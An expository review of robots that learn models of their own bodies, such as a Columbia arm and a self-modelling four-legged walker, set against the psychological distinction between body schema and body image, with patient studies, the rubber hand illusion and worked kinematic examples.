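# Learned Robot Self-Models and the Distinction Between Body Schema and Body Image

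## Body schema, body image and the generality constraint

A robot self-model is a model of a robot's own body (its structure, shape or movement) that the robot stores and uses. Engineers write this model by hand for most robots, but in some research projects the robot learns it by moving and recording what happens. Psychologists and philosophers use the terms "body schema" and "body image" for two ways people represent their own bodies, and roboticists have borrowed these terms to describe what their robots learn. It is not obvious that either term fits, or that using such a model could ever amount to thinking about a body.

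A simple example is a four-jointed robotic arm at Columbia University, described in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, the engineering school's announcement of the work (Evarts, 2019). Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson gave the arm no prior information about its own geometry or about physics. It moved at random and collected about a thousand trajectories of a hundred points each. A neural network trained on this record, and after less than 35 hours its predictions matched the physical arm to within about four centimetres. The arm then had to pick up objects from set places on the ground and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps, and in 44 percent of attempts when it had to carry out the whole movement from the self-model, without external feedback. Kwiatkowski compared the latter to picking up a glass of water with closed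 eyes.

According to the announcement, Lipson regards "self-imaging" as key to giving robots more general abilities and considers the arm's ability to "imagine itself" a step toward machine self-awareness. Yet the arm used its model mostly to bring a gripper to the right place, which is closer to what lets a person bring a fork to their mouth. Newer work also describes self-models in terms of both imagination and control. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid with 29 joints to predict which points in space its body fills, using its joint readings and images from a fixed camera. The robot then brought its hand to within 100 mm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials. They introduce the model by asking whether a robot, like a person with closed eyes, can imagine where its limbs are, and a few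 pages later they describe reaching as the most direct test of the model "as a control interface".

### Motor babbling, kinematic models and forward models

The random phase of the Columbia experiment is an example of motor babbling, in which a robot issues random or exploratory motor commands and records their results, as infants do when they wave their limbs. In *Neurally Plausible Model of Robot Reaching Inspired by Infant Motor Babbling*, Mahoor, MacLennan and McBride (2018) used a period of babbling to shape three layers of neural maps and the connections between them. Their humanoid then planned its reaches by spreading activity through those connections. But uniform babbling may sample redundant regions too often, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. The alternative is goal babbling, in which the robot selects an outcome, such as a place for its hand, and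 learns which commands lead there.

What a robot learns from babbling may be a kinematic model, which gives the positions of body parts from the joint angles and leaves forces out. For an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of length l₁, a forearm of length l₂, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂, the position of the hand is

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

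If the two segments measure 30 cm and 20 cm, with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand is 30 cm out and 20 cm up. An engineer who knows the lengths can write down the equations for the hand's position. A babbling robot has only a long list of joint angles and the resulting hand positions, and its learning program has to find a function that fits the list. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a function may give the position of the gripper but not the space that the rest of the arm takes up. This is one reason for building visual self-models, which a robot learns from camera images of its body.

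A forward model predicts the sensory or bodily result of a motor command. In symbols, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ), where s is the state of the body and u is the command. The two kinds of model overlap, since a command may be a set of joint angles to adopt, but a forward model can also account for speed, load and friction. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey that compares robots with the brain, attributes the prediction of commands' consequences to the cerebellum in people and to the "world model" in robots. It treats deciding what to do as a separate function.

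To reach for something, a robot has to use its self-model in reverse, working from a target position to joint angles. A planning program searches for angles whose predicted hand position falls on the target. For the humanoid, the program adjusted seven joint angles of the left arm step by step, each time in the direction that reduced the predicted distance. The main practical advantage of a self-model is that the robot can do all of this before the arm moves.

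### The two terms for the human body

The body schema is the sensorimotor representation, or set of processes, that guides posture and movement, mostly without awareness. It lets someone climb the stairs while talking to a friend, lifting her feet to the right height without thinking about the length of her legs. The body schema depends heavily on proprioception, the sense of limb position and movement that comes from receptors in muscles, joints and skin. The body image consists of a person's perceptions, beliefs and attitudes about their own body. A shopper who holds up a coat and judges it too narrow for his shoulders is using his body image.

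The French neurologist Pierre Bonnier first used "schema", in 1905, for the spatial organisation of bodily sensations. Later writers build on *Sensory Disturbances from Cerebral Lesions* (1911), in which the British neurologists Head and Holmes tried to explain why some patients with damage to the cerebral cortex could no longer tell how their limbs lay. They argued that a person never perceives a posture directly. Each new posture registers as a change from an earlier one, so there has to be a standard for comparison, which they called a "schema". They compared it to a taximeter, which shows the passenger the distance already converted into shillings and pence. The standard could not be a visual image, because a patient who had lost all sense of posture could still picture his hand with his eyes closed, and went on picturing it in its old place after the examiner had moved it. Head and Holmes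 added another schema, a map of the body's surface, for locating touches on the skin.

Their schema differs somewhat from the modern one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* says that they did not mention action. This is slightly overstated, since they wrote that without schemata nobody could probe with a stick, or use a spoon without watching the plate. But they used the schema mainly to explain how a person recognizes the position of a limb, including a limb that somebody else has moved.

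The distinction then blurred. Paul Schilder used the two terms interchangeably in *The Image and Appearance of the Human Body* (1935), as did many others after him. Gallagher (1986) tried to separate them again in *Body image and body schema*, describing the body image as "a conscious image or representation, owned, but abstract and disintegrated", and the schema as something that works outside consciousness. In his later book, *How the Body Shapes the Mind*, he defines the image as a system of perceptions, feelings and beliefs about one's own body, and the schema as a set of motor capacities and habits that also maintains posture. Most current usage comes from that version, although Gallagher has since argued that the schema is a sensorimotor function and not a representation. If he is right, a model stored in a robot's memory as a representation of its arm is hard to call a schema.

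The main evidence that body schema and body image are distinct comes from patients who seem to lose one and keep the other. Researchers still disagree about how to tell them apart. De Vignemont (2009), in *Body schema and body image*, found that they had used three criteria: whether the representation is available to consciousness, whether it changes quickly or lasts, and whether it serves action or perception (its function). Head and Holmes relied on consciousness and rate of change, the French physiologist Jacques Paillard on function alone, and Gallagher on consciousness and function. Depending on the criteria, neglect of one half of the body can be classified as a damaged schema, as one author does, or as a damaged image, as Gallagher does. De Vignemont also complains that "body image" has no positive definition and seems to cover whatever remains once the schema is excluded. Some neuropsychologists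 have therefore split it into a visual and spatial map of how the body parts fit together and knowledge of the parts' names and uses.

The choice of criterion matters even more for robots, because there is no agreed test for whether a robot is conscious of anything. A definition based on awareness is therefore hard to apply, whereas one based on function can at least be checked against what the robot does.

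### The generality constraint and nonconceptual content

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on conceptual thought called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, someone who can think that her left arm is bent and that the table leg is broken must also be able to think that her left arm is broken and that the table leg is bent. Evans's reason was that a thought has parts. Thinking that one's arm is bent uses the ability to think about the arm and the knowledge of what it is for something to be bent, and each can be used in other thoughts. Philosophers disagree about how much recombination the constraint demands, but the core idea is clear enough to apply to a machine. A function that computes a gripper's position from four joint angles has no obvious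 way to represent a table leg.

Some mental states can represent things without meeting the generality constraint. Nonconceptual content is content that a mental state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to express it. A child can feel how far her knee is bent before she has the concept of an angle, and that feeling can be right or wrong.

The words "my leg is bent" can report either a nonconceptual experience or a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) sets out Christopher Peacocke's distinction between degrees of self-representation. At degree 0, a bodily experience has the content "this leg is bent", which does not represent the subject at all. At degree 1, the experience has the content "my leg is bent", which is still nonconceptual. Only at degree 2 does the subject use a concept of herself to judge that her leg is bent. If Peacocke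 is right, first-person content, which represents something as true of oneself in the way that "I" does in speech, can exist without concepts. A robot might then represent a body as its own without having any thoughts about it.

### Three questions to keep apart

Three questions about a robot self-model need separate answers: whether it resembles a human body schema, a body image or neither; whether it serves only to control movement; and whether it could become conceptual, in the sense that what it represents would meet Evans's generality constraint. A model that an arm uses to reach is not necessarily a body schema, a body schema does not necessarily serve only to control movement, and a model that serves only to control movement is not necessarily unrelated to concepts.

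A self-model can resemble the body schema and still do more than control movement. The schema Head and Holmes described let patients recognise a posture that the examiner had imposed on them, without any action of their own. The Columbia arm also used its model for more than control. Evarts reports that when the researchers replaced one of the arm's parts with a deformed one, the robot detected the change and retrained its self-model. Detecting a change in the body is closer to diagnosis than to control, although one could reply that the diagnosis served only to get the arm reaching again.

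A role in controlling movement does not rule out concepts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who wants to cut a cake into six equal slices and uses her knowledge that 360 divided by 6 is 60 to guide her hand. Conceptual knowledge can guide movement, so the fact that a robot's model guides movement does not show that it is nonconceptual. Likewise, the lack of a role in control does not show that a model is conceptual. A program that compares a predicted gripper position with a measured one and raises an alarm when they differ has no concepts, even though it does not control movement.

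A robot's learned, detailed picture of its own shape might resemble the body image more than the body schema. That would not settle whether the picture is conceptual, because the body image, according to De Vignemont, seems to include both a nonconceptual percept of the body and a concept of it. The psychologist Longo (2016) offers a speculative diagram that places six kinds of body representation on two independent axes, one running from perceptual to conceptual and the other from implicit to explicit. On this scheme, knowing that a representation is open to awareness does not show how conceptual it is.

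Even if a robot met the generality constraint and could think of its arm as bent, broken or longer than the table leg, this would not show whether its self-model was a body schema or a body image, or even that the self-model had changed. A separate system might produce these thoughts while the model that moved the arm stayed the same, much as a woman's opinion about the length of her legs does little to guide her feet on the stairs.

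## Evidence from patients and illusions that the two come apart

People use information about their bodies both to move and to perceive, but a single representation in the brain could serve both purposes. De Vignemont names two kinds of finding that would be evidence for separate representations: brain damage that impairs the one used for action and spares the others, and cases in which action follows different principles from perception. Neurologists have looked for the first kind in patients who have lost bodily sensation, and psychologists have looked for the second by giving healthy people illusions about where their hands are.

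The usual standard of evidence from patients is a double dissociation, in which one patient fails at task A but manages task B, and another does the reverse. The first patient's results prove little on their own, because B may simply be easier. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients' results, so the two tasks probably depend on different processes.

### Paillard's two patients

In 1999, Jacques Paillard presented a double dissociation based on two women with different injuries. *Cognitive and bodily selves*, by Rossetti, Holmes and colleagues, describes the tests. One of the women, AT, had lost sensation from brain damage. She felt nothing when an examiner touched her hand, but to her surprise she could point to the place with significant accuracy. Neurologists call this numbsense, by analogy with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can point at things they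 do not consciously see.

The other woman, GL, had lost touch and proprioception through damage to her peripheral nerves, but she could still feel some heat and cold, so Paillard tested her with thermal stimuli. Her answers were random when she tried to point to the stimulated place on her own body, but very accurate when she named the place or showed it on a picture of the body. Paillard concluded that AT had kept her body schema and lost the use of her body image, and that the reverse was true of GL.

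A later patient, JA, helps to narrow down what survives in numbsense. Damage to the thalamus, which relays sensation to the cortex, had left him without feeling on his right side. He could point to where his arm had been touched with accuracy well above chance, but he could not mark the same spots on a life-sized drawing of the arm. When an examiner moved the arm while he was blindfolded, he could point to it but could not say where it was. Evidently, he could use whatever information remained about location only to move towards the arm itself.

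According to Rossetti and colleagues, pointing in numbsense falls to chance if the patient waits two seconds after a touch, or four seconds in tests of limb position. It also falls to chance if the patient has to name the place aloud while pointing. They propose that naming calls up a conscious representation of the touch, which is empty in these patients and disrupts the process guiding the hand.

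GL's case is weaker evidence than JA's. To point without looking, a person has to know where both the pointing hand and the target are, and GL could not feel the position of either hand, so her failure may have been one of motor control. Rossetti and colleagues thought it crucial to find out whether she could point correctly with her eyes open. She apparently could, since De Vignemont quotes Travieso, Pilar and Gomila (2007), who report that with vision GL pointed equally well towards her hand and towards a picture. The two cases also differ in timing, because JA's stroke was recent and GL had lived with her condition for more than ten years.

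The evidence from numbsense also has a problem. When people are asked whether they felt a touch, they have to decide how strong a signal must be to count, which they don't have to do when asked to point to it. Harris, Karlov and Clifford (2006) gave healthy people equivalent forced-choice versions of both tasks and found that they could not point to touches they had failed to detect. They suspected that numbsense would disappear if patients were tested the same way. This objection is weaker for JA, who, according to Rossetti and colleagues, failed to detect touches even in a forced-choice test.

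*A double dissociation between somatosensory processing for perception and action* (Anema, van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2009) avoided several of these problems by comparing two stroke patients who could still feel touch. JO and KE each pointed with one hand to the place where an examiner had touched the other, and then pointed to the same place on a map of the hand. JO was accurate only on her own hand, and KE only on the map. They did about equally well at returning an arm to a position it had held before the examiner moved it, so a difference in proprioception does not explain the result.

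De Vignemont considers this perhaps the most convincing case for the distinction, though she notes that little is known about the patients' lesions. She adds that both must have kept a working sensorimotor representation of the hand they pointed with, because it reached the target in one condition or the other. If so, KE had lost at most the part of his body schema that represents the touched hand as a target.

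The dissociation may vary along a single limb. *Feeling without localizing*, a case study of a patient with damage to the left parietal lobe, reports that the patient located touches on the right arm better by pointing than by naming the body part. Both pointing and naming were less accurate for touches on the hand and fingers.

### Ian Waterman

Ian Waterman has much the same condition as GL. At 19 he had a fever, which doctors never diagnosed, and lost nearly all touch and proprioception from the neck down, though he could still feel pain and temperature. According to *IW*, a book chapter about him, he woke after three days unable to sit up, walk or feed himself, although he was not paralysed. Jonathan Cole, a neurologist who met him in the mid-1980s, recalls in OUPblog's *Movement without touch* that he could scarcely believe the story, because Waterman had walked to the clinic and sat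 chatting calmly.

Waterman had taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about what they were doing. Gallagher and Cole (1995) argued that he had lost most of his body schema and was using his body image in its place. Longo (2016) explains in *Types of Body Representation* that this argument depends on how much effort his movements take. They are not automatic and need constant attention, which is why Cole described Waterman's life as a "daily marathon".

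De Vignemont rejects this interpretation. Blind people rely on proprioception in place of vision, and nobody says that they lack a body schema. In her view, deafferented patients (those who, like GL and Waterman, have lost these sensory signals) still have a sensorimotor representation that guides movement, but it gives more weight to vision. She compares them to drivers, who attend to everything while learning and later drive without thinking. Some patients can talk while they move. KS, who was born without touch or proprioception, writes and draws as other people do, even while repeating words she hears. KS's case supports this view, although she never had an ordinary schema to lose and has had her whole life to practise.

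The two sides disagree partly because they use different criteria. Gallagher's definition requires the schema to work outside consciousness, so needing constant attention to move is evidence against having one. If only function matters, Waterman has a body schema because something represents his limbs well enough to guide them, even though the information comes through his eyes.

### The rubber hand illusion

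In the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998, a participant sits with one arm hidden behind a screen and looks at a rubber hand on the table. An experimenter strokes the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two paintbrushes at the same time. Soon most participants say they feel the brush where they see it touching the rubber hand, and many feel the rubber hand is theirs, although they know it is not. They also judge their real hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is, an error psychologists call proprioceptive drift. The effect does not occur if the brushes move out of sync.

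The illusion depends on the rubber hand's posture and form as well as on timing. It weakens if the rubber hand's posture does not match the real hand's, or if the rubber hand is a left hand and the participant's is a right. A difference in skin colour has no apparent effect, but an object that does not look like a body part does not produce the illusion. Longo infers that the body image can include anything that looks like a body, even if it does not look like one's own.

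Research on vision gave psychologists a reason to test whether the rubber hand illusion affects actions. People who look at the inside of a hollow face mask see it as bulging outwards. Yet when asked to flick a small magnet off it quickly, they reach to where the magnet really is, about eight inches from where it appears to be. If the body schema is separate from the body image, reaching might also be unaffected by the rubber hand illusion.

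Marjolein Kammers, De Vignemont and two colleagues (2009) tested this. They stroked participants' index fingers, either in or out of time with the rubber hand, and then hid the rubber hand and the real ones. Participants said where they felt their stroked hand was. Without visual feedback, they also quickly reached for the stroked hand with the other, reached for the other hand with the stroked one, and grasped a stick with both. Their verbal judgements drifted towards the rubber hand, but their movements did not. When they judged the hand's position again after reaching accurately, they were still wrong. De Vignemont writes that they knew how to get to their hand but not where it was.

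Botvinick and Cohen had also found drift in pointing, but their participants could move slowly and make adjustments. De Vignemont argues that slow pointing is a way of reporting a location, whereas a fast reach is purely an action. This is plausible, but it means that only certain movements are immune to the illusion.

Kammers, Kootker and colleagues (2009), in *How many motoric body representations can we grasp?*, then found that the illusion does affect grasping. They posed the participant's hand and the rubber hand as if about to grasp something, with the rubber hand's grip either matching the participant's or set at a different width. They then stroked the finger and thumb of each hand. When participants afterwards grasped an object, the width of the rubber hand's grip influenced how far they opened their own hand, but only after synchronous stroking.

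De Vignemont replies that the earlier study measured the path of the hand, while the later one measured how wide it opened. Separate motor programs seem to control reaching and grasping, since one patient with damage to both parietal lobes could reach for objects but not grasp them properly. The reaching study also included actions that involved both hands, whereas the grasping study used only the hand that had undergone the illusion. Either difference might explain the results.

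Other experiments have found that illusions can also affect reaching. In one, participants actively stroked with a brush while watching two fake hands move, and their later reaches showed errors. In another series, people reached with a hand hidden behind a mirror. Seeing a rubber hand disturbed their reaches more than seeing a wooden block, but less than seeing a real hand. The 2009 reaching study still shows that a person can feel a hand in one place and reach for it accurately in another, which is hard to explain if a single fixed estimate of position is used for both. But the later results rule out a body schema that illusions never affect.

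### Two representations, three or six

De Vignemont objects more broadly that the two-part scheme fits the clinical data poorly. She lists more than thirty disorders of bodily awareness. If Cotard syndrome (the belief that one's body is dead and rotting) and finger agnosia (an inability to tell one's fingers apart) are both disorders of the body image, the term explains very little. But positing a separate representation for every disorder would make the list of representations almost endless.

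Even the best-known disorders are hard to classify as disorders of the body schema or the body image. People with ideomotor apraxia have trouble with skilled movements that weakness or loss of sensation does not explain. Some researchers attribute this to a damaged body schema, because these patients aim badly when they cannot see their hand and have difficulty with some tasks that involve imagining movements. Georg Goldenberg (1995) attributed it to impaired general knowledge of the human body, because the patients also failed to arrange the limbs of a life-sized mannequin to match a posture, which should not require a schema of one's own body. De Vignemont suspects that a damaged schema is only part of the problem.

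Part of the difficulty is that neuropsychologists interpret the same test differently. Paillard took pointing to a part of one's own body as a measure of the schema, whereas others have taken it as a measure of the image. De Vignemont breaks the task into steps. To point with the right hand to a touch on the leg, the brain has to locate the hand, identify the leg as the part touched, work out where the leg is relative to the hand, and find the spot on the leg. Some of these steps need sensorimotor information and others need a map of the body. The kind of error can help show whether the schema or the image is impaired. Pointing to the wrong side of the palm suggests a problem with the schema, while pointing to the arm instead of the hand suggests a problem with the image.

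Schwoebel and Coslett (2005) are among the neuropsychologists who keep the body schema but split the body image in two. They call the map of the body's parts the body structural description, and the knowledge about those parts body semantics. Each of the three representations has its own tests. Imagined movement tests the schema, pointing to parts of one's own body or a pictured one tests the structural description, and matching parts to functions and objects tests the semantics. Each also has its own disorder:

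- apraxia for the schema
- autotopagnosia, an inability to locate parts of one's own body, for the structural description
- a selective loss of words for body parts for the semantics

The scheme is more precise about the body image, but the dispute over apraxia still applies to it. Autotopagnosia is also puzzling if patients have lost the representation behind their conscious judgements about their bodies, because they can usually still use the parts they cannot find and do not notice that anything is wrong. One patient, asked to build a picture of a body from tiles, did about as well as a child of four to six and was happy with the result.

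Longo lists six kinds of body representation. Besides the body image, the body schema, the structural description and semantic knowledge, he includes the superficial schema, which is Head and Holmes's map for locating touches on the skin, and a "body model" of the body's size and shape, which the brain needs to interpret other signals. For example, the brain can use the angle between the two eyes to judge how far away an object is only if it also represents the distance between them. There is good evidence for the superficial schema. Two patients misplaced touches on the hand, mostly towards the wrist, but kept the touches' relative positions right. They seemed to have an intact map of the skin and a faulty link from that map to the hand.

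Longo admits there is no general theory of how his six kinds are related, and researchers identified them at different times from different sorts of evidence. So it is hard to say whether six is the right number. But all three schemes include a body schema that guides action, and they differ mostly in how they divide up the rest.

### How the schema and the image affect each other

The two representations are also hard to separate strictly because each seems to influence the other. In numbsense, trying to name the place of a touch ruins the patient's pointing, so a conscious task can disrupt a sensorimotor one. Sensorimotor processing can also affect conscious awareness. Rossetti and colleagues describe a 1987 study of four patients with damage to the right side of the brain who were unaware of their own paralysis. Stimulating the organs of balance improved awareness in two of them. Fifteen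 minutes after the stimulation, one patient spontaneously remarked that the limbs had always moved before but were now blocked. De Vignemont and two colleagues later proposed that the schema and the image recalibrate each other when they differ too much or for too long, but nobody has worked out the rules.

De Vignemont also suggests a Bayesian account of how the differences could arise in the first place. The brain starts with a prior estimate of how likely each position of the hand is, and revises it in the light of sensory signals:

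P(position | signals) ∝ P(signals | position) × P(position)

The brain gives more weight to more reliable signals, and the weights can depend on the task. Suppose vision places a hand 15 cm to the left of where proprioception places it. If vision gets two thirds of the weight, the combined estimate is 10 cm to the left; if it gets one third, the estimate is 5 cm to the left. The brain then turns its estimate into a judgement or a movement, and a mistake may matter more when reaching than when answering a question. De Vignemont speculates that a single stream of signals could produce two kinds of representation in this way. The same mathematics is also compatible with a single process with different settings, and the illusion experiments do not clearly favour either view.

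### Features that can be tested in a robot

Function is the criterion that best withstands these objections, but it must be defined carefully. De Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021), in *What is the body schema?*, point out that if a "representation of a body for action" only has to contribute to planning and controlling movement, there is nothing specific about it. De Vignemont's earlier, narrower definition requires that the representation carry information about the moving body part and that the motor system use that information to guide the movement. She describes the schema as supplying limb sizes and joint angles to an inverse model, which computes the commands needed to reach a goal. A forward model then predicts the resulting posture, and sensory feedback updates it.

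Time scale distinguishes the schema from the image less well. Longo describes the schema as constantly changing and the image as stable, but the schema also needs stable information. To switch on a light, a person needs to know the length of her arm as well as its present position, and the length may not have changed for ten years. The image can also change quickly. The rubber hand illusion shifts it within minutes, although many amputees still feel a missing limb long after losing it.

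Reportability helps distinguish the body image from the body schema, but it is not decisive. People can consciously imagine making a movement, and De Vignemont takes this to mean that the schema's output is sometimes conscious. People can also be aware of something they fail to report. In a robot, at least, an experimenter can check what information reaches the reporting system without first settling whether the robot is conscious.

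The feeling that something is part of one's own body is partly independent of control over it. In one experiment with macaques, neurons that responded to objects near the hand also began to respond to objects near a rake, but only when the monkey used the rake to fetch food. Longo treats this as evidence that tools become part of the body schema. Yet objects that do not look like body parts do not produce the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own. Some patients with brain damage also deny that an arm is theirs, and one insisted that her arm belonged to her mother.

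Such denials may reflect a shortage of information. Rossetti and colleagues showed healthy people photographs of their own and other people's hands. When each photograph appeared for 67 milliseconds, participants recognised their own hands better than chance and without bias. At 17 milliseconds they were guessing, and they answered "not mine" about 70 percent of the time, even though they knew that half the hands were their own. A robot that rejects its own arm might likewise have a good self-model but too little data.

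| Feature | Typical of a body schema | Typical of a body image | What to check in a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Supplies the posture and limb sizes that guide a movement | Supports perception and judgement of the body | Whether reaching gets worse when the model is altered or removed |
| Availability to report | Mostly unavailable, except perhaps in imagined movement | Usually available, in words or on a drawing | Whether anything besides the motor controller can use the model's contents |
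| Format | Sensorimotor, usable directly in movement | A visual and spatial map, or concepts and words | Whether the robot can apply the same information to a picture or to another body |
| Time scale | Posture changes constantly; limb size lasts | Mostly lasting, but illusions can shift it in minutes | Which contents change with each movement and which persist; weak evidence alone |
| Attribution to oneself | Can include a tool that the user does not regard as part of herself | Includes feeling or judging that a limb is one's own | Whether the robot represents the body as its own or only controls it |

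## Robots that infer their own structure from movement data

A robot's joint sensors measure only angles, which give its posture but not the lengths of its limbs. Engineers normally enter the lengths by hand. In three projects, published in 2006, 2019 and 2023, engineers left out much of the description of the robot's body, and its program had to infer what was missing from the results of movement.

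### A two-link example

The flat arm with a shoulder and an elbow shows how this is possible. Its two equations use the lengths l₁ and l₂ and the joint angles θ₁ and θ₂ to give the hand's position in metres.

Suppose the program contains these equations but not the lengths, and a sensor reports where the hand is. Two candidate models remain: A has an upper arm of 0.30 and a forearm of 0.20, and B has 0.25 for both. With both angles at 0 the arm is straight, and both models predict a hand position of (0.50, 0). Finding the hand there confirms only the total length. Swinging the straight arm from the shoulder doesn't help, since both models place the hand on the same circle.

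Bending the elbow to 90° separates them. A predicts (0.30, 0.20) and B predicts (0.25, 0.25), about 7 cm away. If the sensor reports (0.30, 0.20), the program can discard B. The gap between the two predictions depends only on the elbow:

gap = 0.10 sin(θ₂ / 2)

At 10° the gap is less than 1 cm, which a cheap sensor could miss. At 180°, with the forearm folded back along the upper arm, it reaches 10 cm. A robot that can run only one test should therefore fold its elbow as far as it will go. The program can calculate this before testing which candidate is right, because the gap depends only on the predictions.

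Suppose A is correct and the arm loses the last 8 cm of its forearm, so l₂ falls to 0.12. With the arm straight, the model predicts that the hand will be 0.50 from the shoulder, and the sensor measures 0.42. The 8 cm error shows that the arm has changed, but a shorter upper arm would produce the same reading. With the elbow at 90°, the hand is at (0.30, 0.12) instead of the predicted (0.30, 0.20). The whole error is now along the forearm, so if only one link has changed, it must be the forearm.

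Once the program has refitted l₂, it can plan movements again without first trying them on the physical arm. The hand can now reach only points between 18 and 42 cm from the shoulder, down from a range of 10 to 50 cm. To return to (0.30, 0.20), the arm now needs about 16° at the shoulder and 69° at the elbow, instead of 0° and 90°.

Damage can cause an unexpected reading, but so can an outside push or a faulty sensor. *Building a robotic self*, a paper on robots and mirrors, instead uses prediction error to estimate the likelihood that the robot itself produced a movement.

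### Learning from disagreement

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, applied this approach to a four-legged walking robot. The robot had eight motorised joints, eight joint-angle sensors and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. The joint sensors only checked that the motors had reached the commanded angles. The program learned about the robot's shape only from how the body tilted when the legs moved.

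Each self-model was a simulated robot, made of limbs connected in a particular way, and the program could put it through the same movements as the real one. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records the resulting tilt.
2. A search program varies simulated bodies at random and improves them until it has 15 candidates that fit the record.
3. A second search looks for the movement on which the candidates disagree most, meaning that their predictions of the tilt differ most.
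4. The robot makes that movement, and the program refits the candidates to the enlarged record.
5. After 16 rounds of this, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches, in simulation, for a gait that carries it forward. The physical robot then performs the gait.

If ŷᵢ(a) is the tilt that candidate i predicts for movement a, and ȳ(a) is the average of the 15 predictions, one natural measure of disagreement is

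D(a) = (1/15) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ(a) − ȳ(a))²

In the third step, the program chooses the movement with the largest disagreement, such as folding the elbow in the case of the two-link arm. This differs from both uniform babbling and goal babbling because the program chooses a movement for what it will reveal about the body rather than where it will take a limb.

The computation was meant to spare the physical robot from having to test many movements. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not recover from an injury by trying hundreds of thousands of movements, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". The paper gives a lower figure for trial and error, hundreds or thousands of tests, but that is still a lot for a robot with a broken leg. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) lists learning times of two hours, ten hours and more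 than fifteen hours among earlier experiments in which six-legged robots learned to walk.

To test whether choosing the movements mattered, Bongard and his colleagues compared the procedure with two baselines. In one, the robot made all its movements at random before the program fitted its models to the results. In the other, the program refitted its models after each movement, but the next movement was random. Each method had 30 runs on the intact robot and 30 after damage, with 16 physical movements per run and roughly the same amount of computation.

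| Method | Runs that found the correct connections between limbs | Mean model error, intact robot | Mean error in the length of the damaged leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
| Movements chosen by disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

Alternating between movement and modelling brought almost no benefit on the intact robot. Choosing the movements helped, but 13 successes against 8 is a modest lead in samples of this size, and even this best method got the layout of the intact body wrong in 17 of 30 runs. The result after damage is more convincing, because the error fell by more than half and varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm against about 3 cm for each baseline.

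The program could not directly detect which runs had gone wrong. The researchers found that candidates that disagreed more at the end of a run tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.425. Using only information available to the program, they therefore chose the run whose candidates agreed most and used its best model for everything that followed. The walking results still depend on a run selected from 30, which took 480 physical movements in total, and a typical run of 16 movements might have produced a model useless for walking.

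The program used the chosen model to produce 30 gaits, each from a different random start. The robot performed all of them, along with 30 random behaviours for comparison. The planned gaits carried it forward, while the random behaviours showed no such trend. The distances it travelled differed somewhat from the predictions, which Bongard and his colleagues attributed to friction and to symmetrical postures that make it hard to predict which way the body will go.

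They then removed the lower part of one leg. The program restarted from its best model, inferred that a leg had become shorter, and found a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. There is less evidence for walking after damage than for walking with the intact robot, because the paper plots the final positions for all 30 of the original gaits but illustrates the damaged robot's walking with an example gait and a film. Later accounts overstate the damage. For example, *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* describes the loss of a whole leg.

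### What the four-legged robot had in advance

Bongard and his colleagues say that the robot recovered its structure "with little prior knowledge". That is fair, but the result depended heavily on the knowledge they did supply. The search covered only bodies with eight limbs in a planar arrangement, though the limbs could form chains or branching trees. The simulator contained the physics, and the designers chose forward movement as the goal.

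After damage, the program had even less to discover, because it kept the connections it had already inferred and could change only the sizes of the limbs. This was enough to represent a missing piece of leg, but a jammed joint could have been represented only as a body with the wrong proportions. The algorithm allows either an unexpected reading or an outside signal to restart the modelling, so the experiments are better evidence that the robot could diagnose an injury than that it could detect one.

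The two-link arm shows why such assumptions save so many movements. If the program already contains the equations, it only needs to find the link lengths, l₁ and l₂. One accurate measurement with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90° is enough, because x then equals l₁ and y equals l₂.

A follow-up study, *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009), showed that several four-legged robots with similar bodies could model themselves faster by sharing self-models. A robot can thus start from a description that another robot inferred from its own movements. The description does not specify which of the two robots it is about. It becomes a model of a particular robot's body when that robot tests it against its own movements and plans with it.

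The content of these models also does not fit the human distinction between body schema and body image. *Body Schema in Robotics* (Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues, 2010) places a representation of how the forearm joins the upper arm in the body structural description, and so in the body image. The four-legged robot inferred connections of this kind, but its program used them to produce a gait, which is a function of a body schema. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has since drawn on the robot for his theory of the self.

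### A neural network in place of a simulated body

Hoffmann and colleagues organise their review of robot body models mainly by whether the representation is explicit or implicit. The two-link equations are explicit because they contain the length of the forearm as a single number that anyone can look up. A neural network trained on the same arm may predict just as well, but it is implicit because the length of the forearm is spread over many connection weights.

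Bongard and his colleagues decided against using neural networks as the robot's self-model, although they thought networks were more biologically plausible. They wanted to check by eye whether a model had the right shape, which is easy with a simulated body and hard with a network. They also needed the model to predict whether a gait would move the robot forward, which the sensors did not measure. A network trained only on tilt can predict only tilt, but the program can score a gait by how the simulated body moves.

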